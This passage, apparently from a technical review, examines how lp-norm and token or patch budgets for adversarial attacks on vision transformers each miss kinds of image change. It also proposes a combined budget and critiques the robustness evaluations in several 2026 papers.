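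Dai and colleagues therefore add a training penalty for the distance between the scores of clean and attacked images. On a sequence that included l2, spatial and colour attacks, this improved union accuracy by 5.48%. The theorem doesn't require one budget to contain the other, so it applies to a norm attack paired with a token attack, but then both terms have to be small. Training that limits how far an l-infinity attack can move the scores does not guarantee a small $\Delta$ for a token attack, which can change individual values much more. The experiments covered 12 types of attack but no patch or token attacks, so they don't show how well the penalty would work against those.

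### What a norm ball misses

A model can score well against PGD and still fail almost completely when a few tokens are changed completely, because the usual norm balls exclude large local changes. The adversarially trained DeiT-Ti kept 64.46% accuracy under PGD at 0.2/255, about 2 points below its clean accuracy, but fell below 1% with four tokens attacked.

Norm attacks also reveal little about which parts of the image a network relies on. PGD can raise the loss by making small changes to all 196 tokens, so its success doesn't show whether changing any one of them alone could have changed the answer. A token attack tests this, so it can reveal that a network depends too heavily on single tokens, and the fooling rate at each position shows where. This is useful even if you don't expect an attacker to use tokens, for example when comparing global attention with Swin's windows.

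### What a token budget misses

A token budget, conversely, excludes faint changes spread over the whole image, even though PGD at 0.005, little more than one grey level, reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 2.91%.

The number of tokens is also a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the attack. Fu and colleagues' uncapped attack produces an obvious square of noise. They judge from example images that the attack is easier to see when it rewrites more tokens and harder to see when the change is capped. They also judge that scattered pixel changes look like impulse noise. Yet Joshi and colleagues show images with 20 attacked tokens that look almost unchanged until the differences are brightened tenfold. A claim about visibility therefore needs a separate limit on pixel changes or, better, a test with people.

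The positions of the tokens also matter. Four tokens in a block use the same budget as four in the corners of the image, but a defender can cover the block with one modest mask and would need several for the corners. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, for example, was much lower for two separate squares than for one square of the same total area. Reporting contiguous and scattered attacks separately would show how much of an attacker's success depends on being able to scatter the tokens.

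A large local change can alter what the picture shows. Suppose a bird fills a 32 by 32 square aligned with the token grid, and the rest of the photograph is a tree. An attacker with four tokens can paint leaves over the bird. A classifier that then answers "tree" is correct for the new picture, but robust accuracy counts the answer as an error because the label is still "bird", so even a perfect classifier would score below 100%. An l-infinity attack at 8/255 can't erase the bird this way, which is one reason researchers can usually keep the original label.

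At small budgets, covering the object probably explains few of the published failures. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary corruption of four random tokens hardly affected the networks, and Khanal and colleagues point out that LaVAN's patches work without overlapping the main object. But random tokens are a weak control for an attacker who chooses the position after seeing the image. A better control would put a plain grey square, or a piece of the background, in each position the attacker chose. If the plain square caused the same error, the problem would be the missing object and not the adversarial pattern. Researchers could also forbid the attack from touching the object, though this would narrow the budget.

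### Covering both kinds of change

Some attackers could combine a strong local change with a faint one everywhere else. A budget for this would allow at most K tokens to contain any change larger than ε:

$$\mathcal{J}_{K,\epsilon}(x)=\{\,x' : |\{b : \lVert x'_b-x_b\rVert_\infty>\epsilon\}|\le K\,\}$$

This combined budget is the K-token budget when ε = 0 and the l-infinity ball when K = 0. Otherwise it contains both, along with images that neither allows. Joshi and colleagues' mixed-norm budget permits only changes that satisfy both limits, which makes the attacker weaker. Kumar and Agarwal tested something similar to the combined budget when they added noise to images with patches, and they argue that testing patches alone understates the danger. Their noise was random, so an attacker who optimised it together with the patch could do more damage.

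### What current papers test

Norm attacks are still a common default. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) defines an adversarial perturbation by an lp norm ball, naming the l-infinity, l2 and l0 norms. The l0 norm covers sparse attacks but doesn't group pixels into tokens. The leaderboard in *Evaluating the Evaluators* also sorts attacks by lp norm.

Leaving out patch and token attacks matters more for a network that selects which tokens to process. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, from July 2026, adds such a selection step to every block of a DeiT network. It tests the network with 12 attacks, ten based on the l-infinity norm and two on l2, but no patch or token attacks. The selection step might discard an adversarial token before it affects the prediction. An attacker might also be able to design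 a token that the network always selects, or one that makes the network discard the tokens showing the object. Norm attacks can't show which of these would happen.

The norm results look weaker in the worst case. The paper reports average accuracy under attack of 33.3% for the new network and 26.3% for DeiT-S on ImageNet100, a 100-label version of ImageNet. Those averages include a test with ordinary random noise, and without it they are 29.7% and 22.3%. The strongest attack reduced accuracy to 2.5% and 0.8%, so union accuracy can be no higher than that for either network. The new network's selection is also a yes-or-no comparison, which gives gradient attacks no useful slope to follow. An attack that replaced the comparison with a smooth approximation might lower that network's accuracy further.
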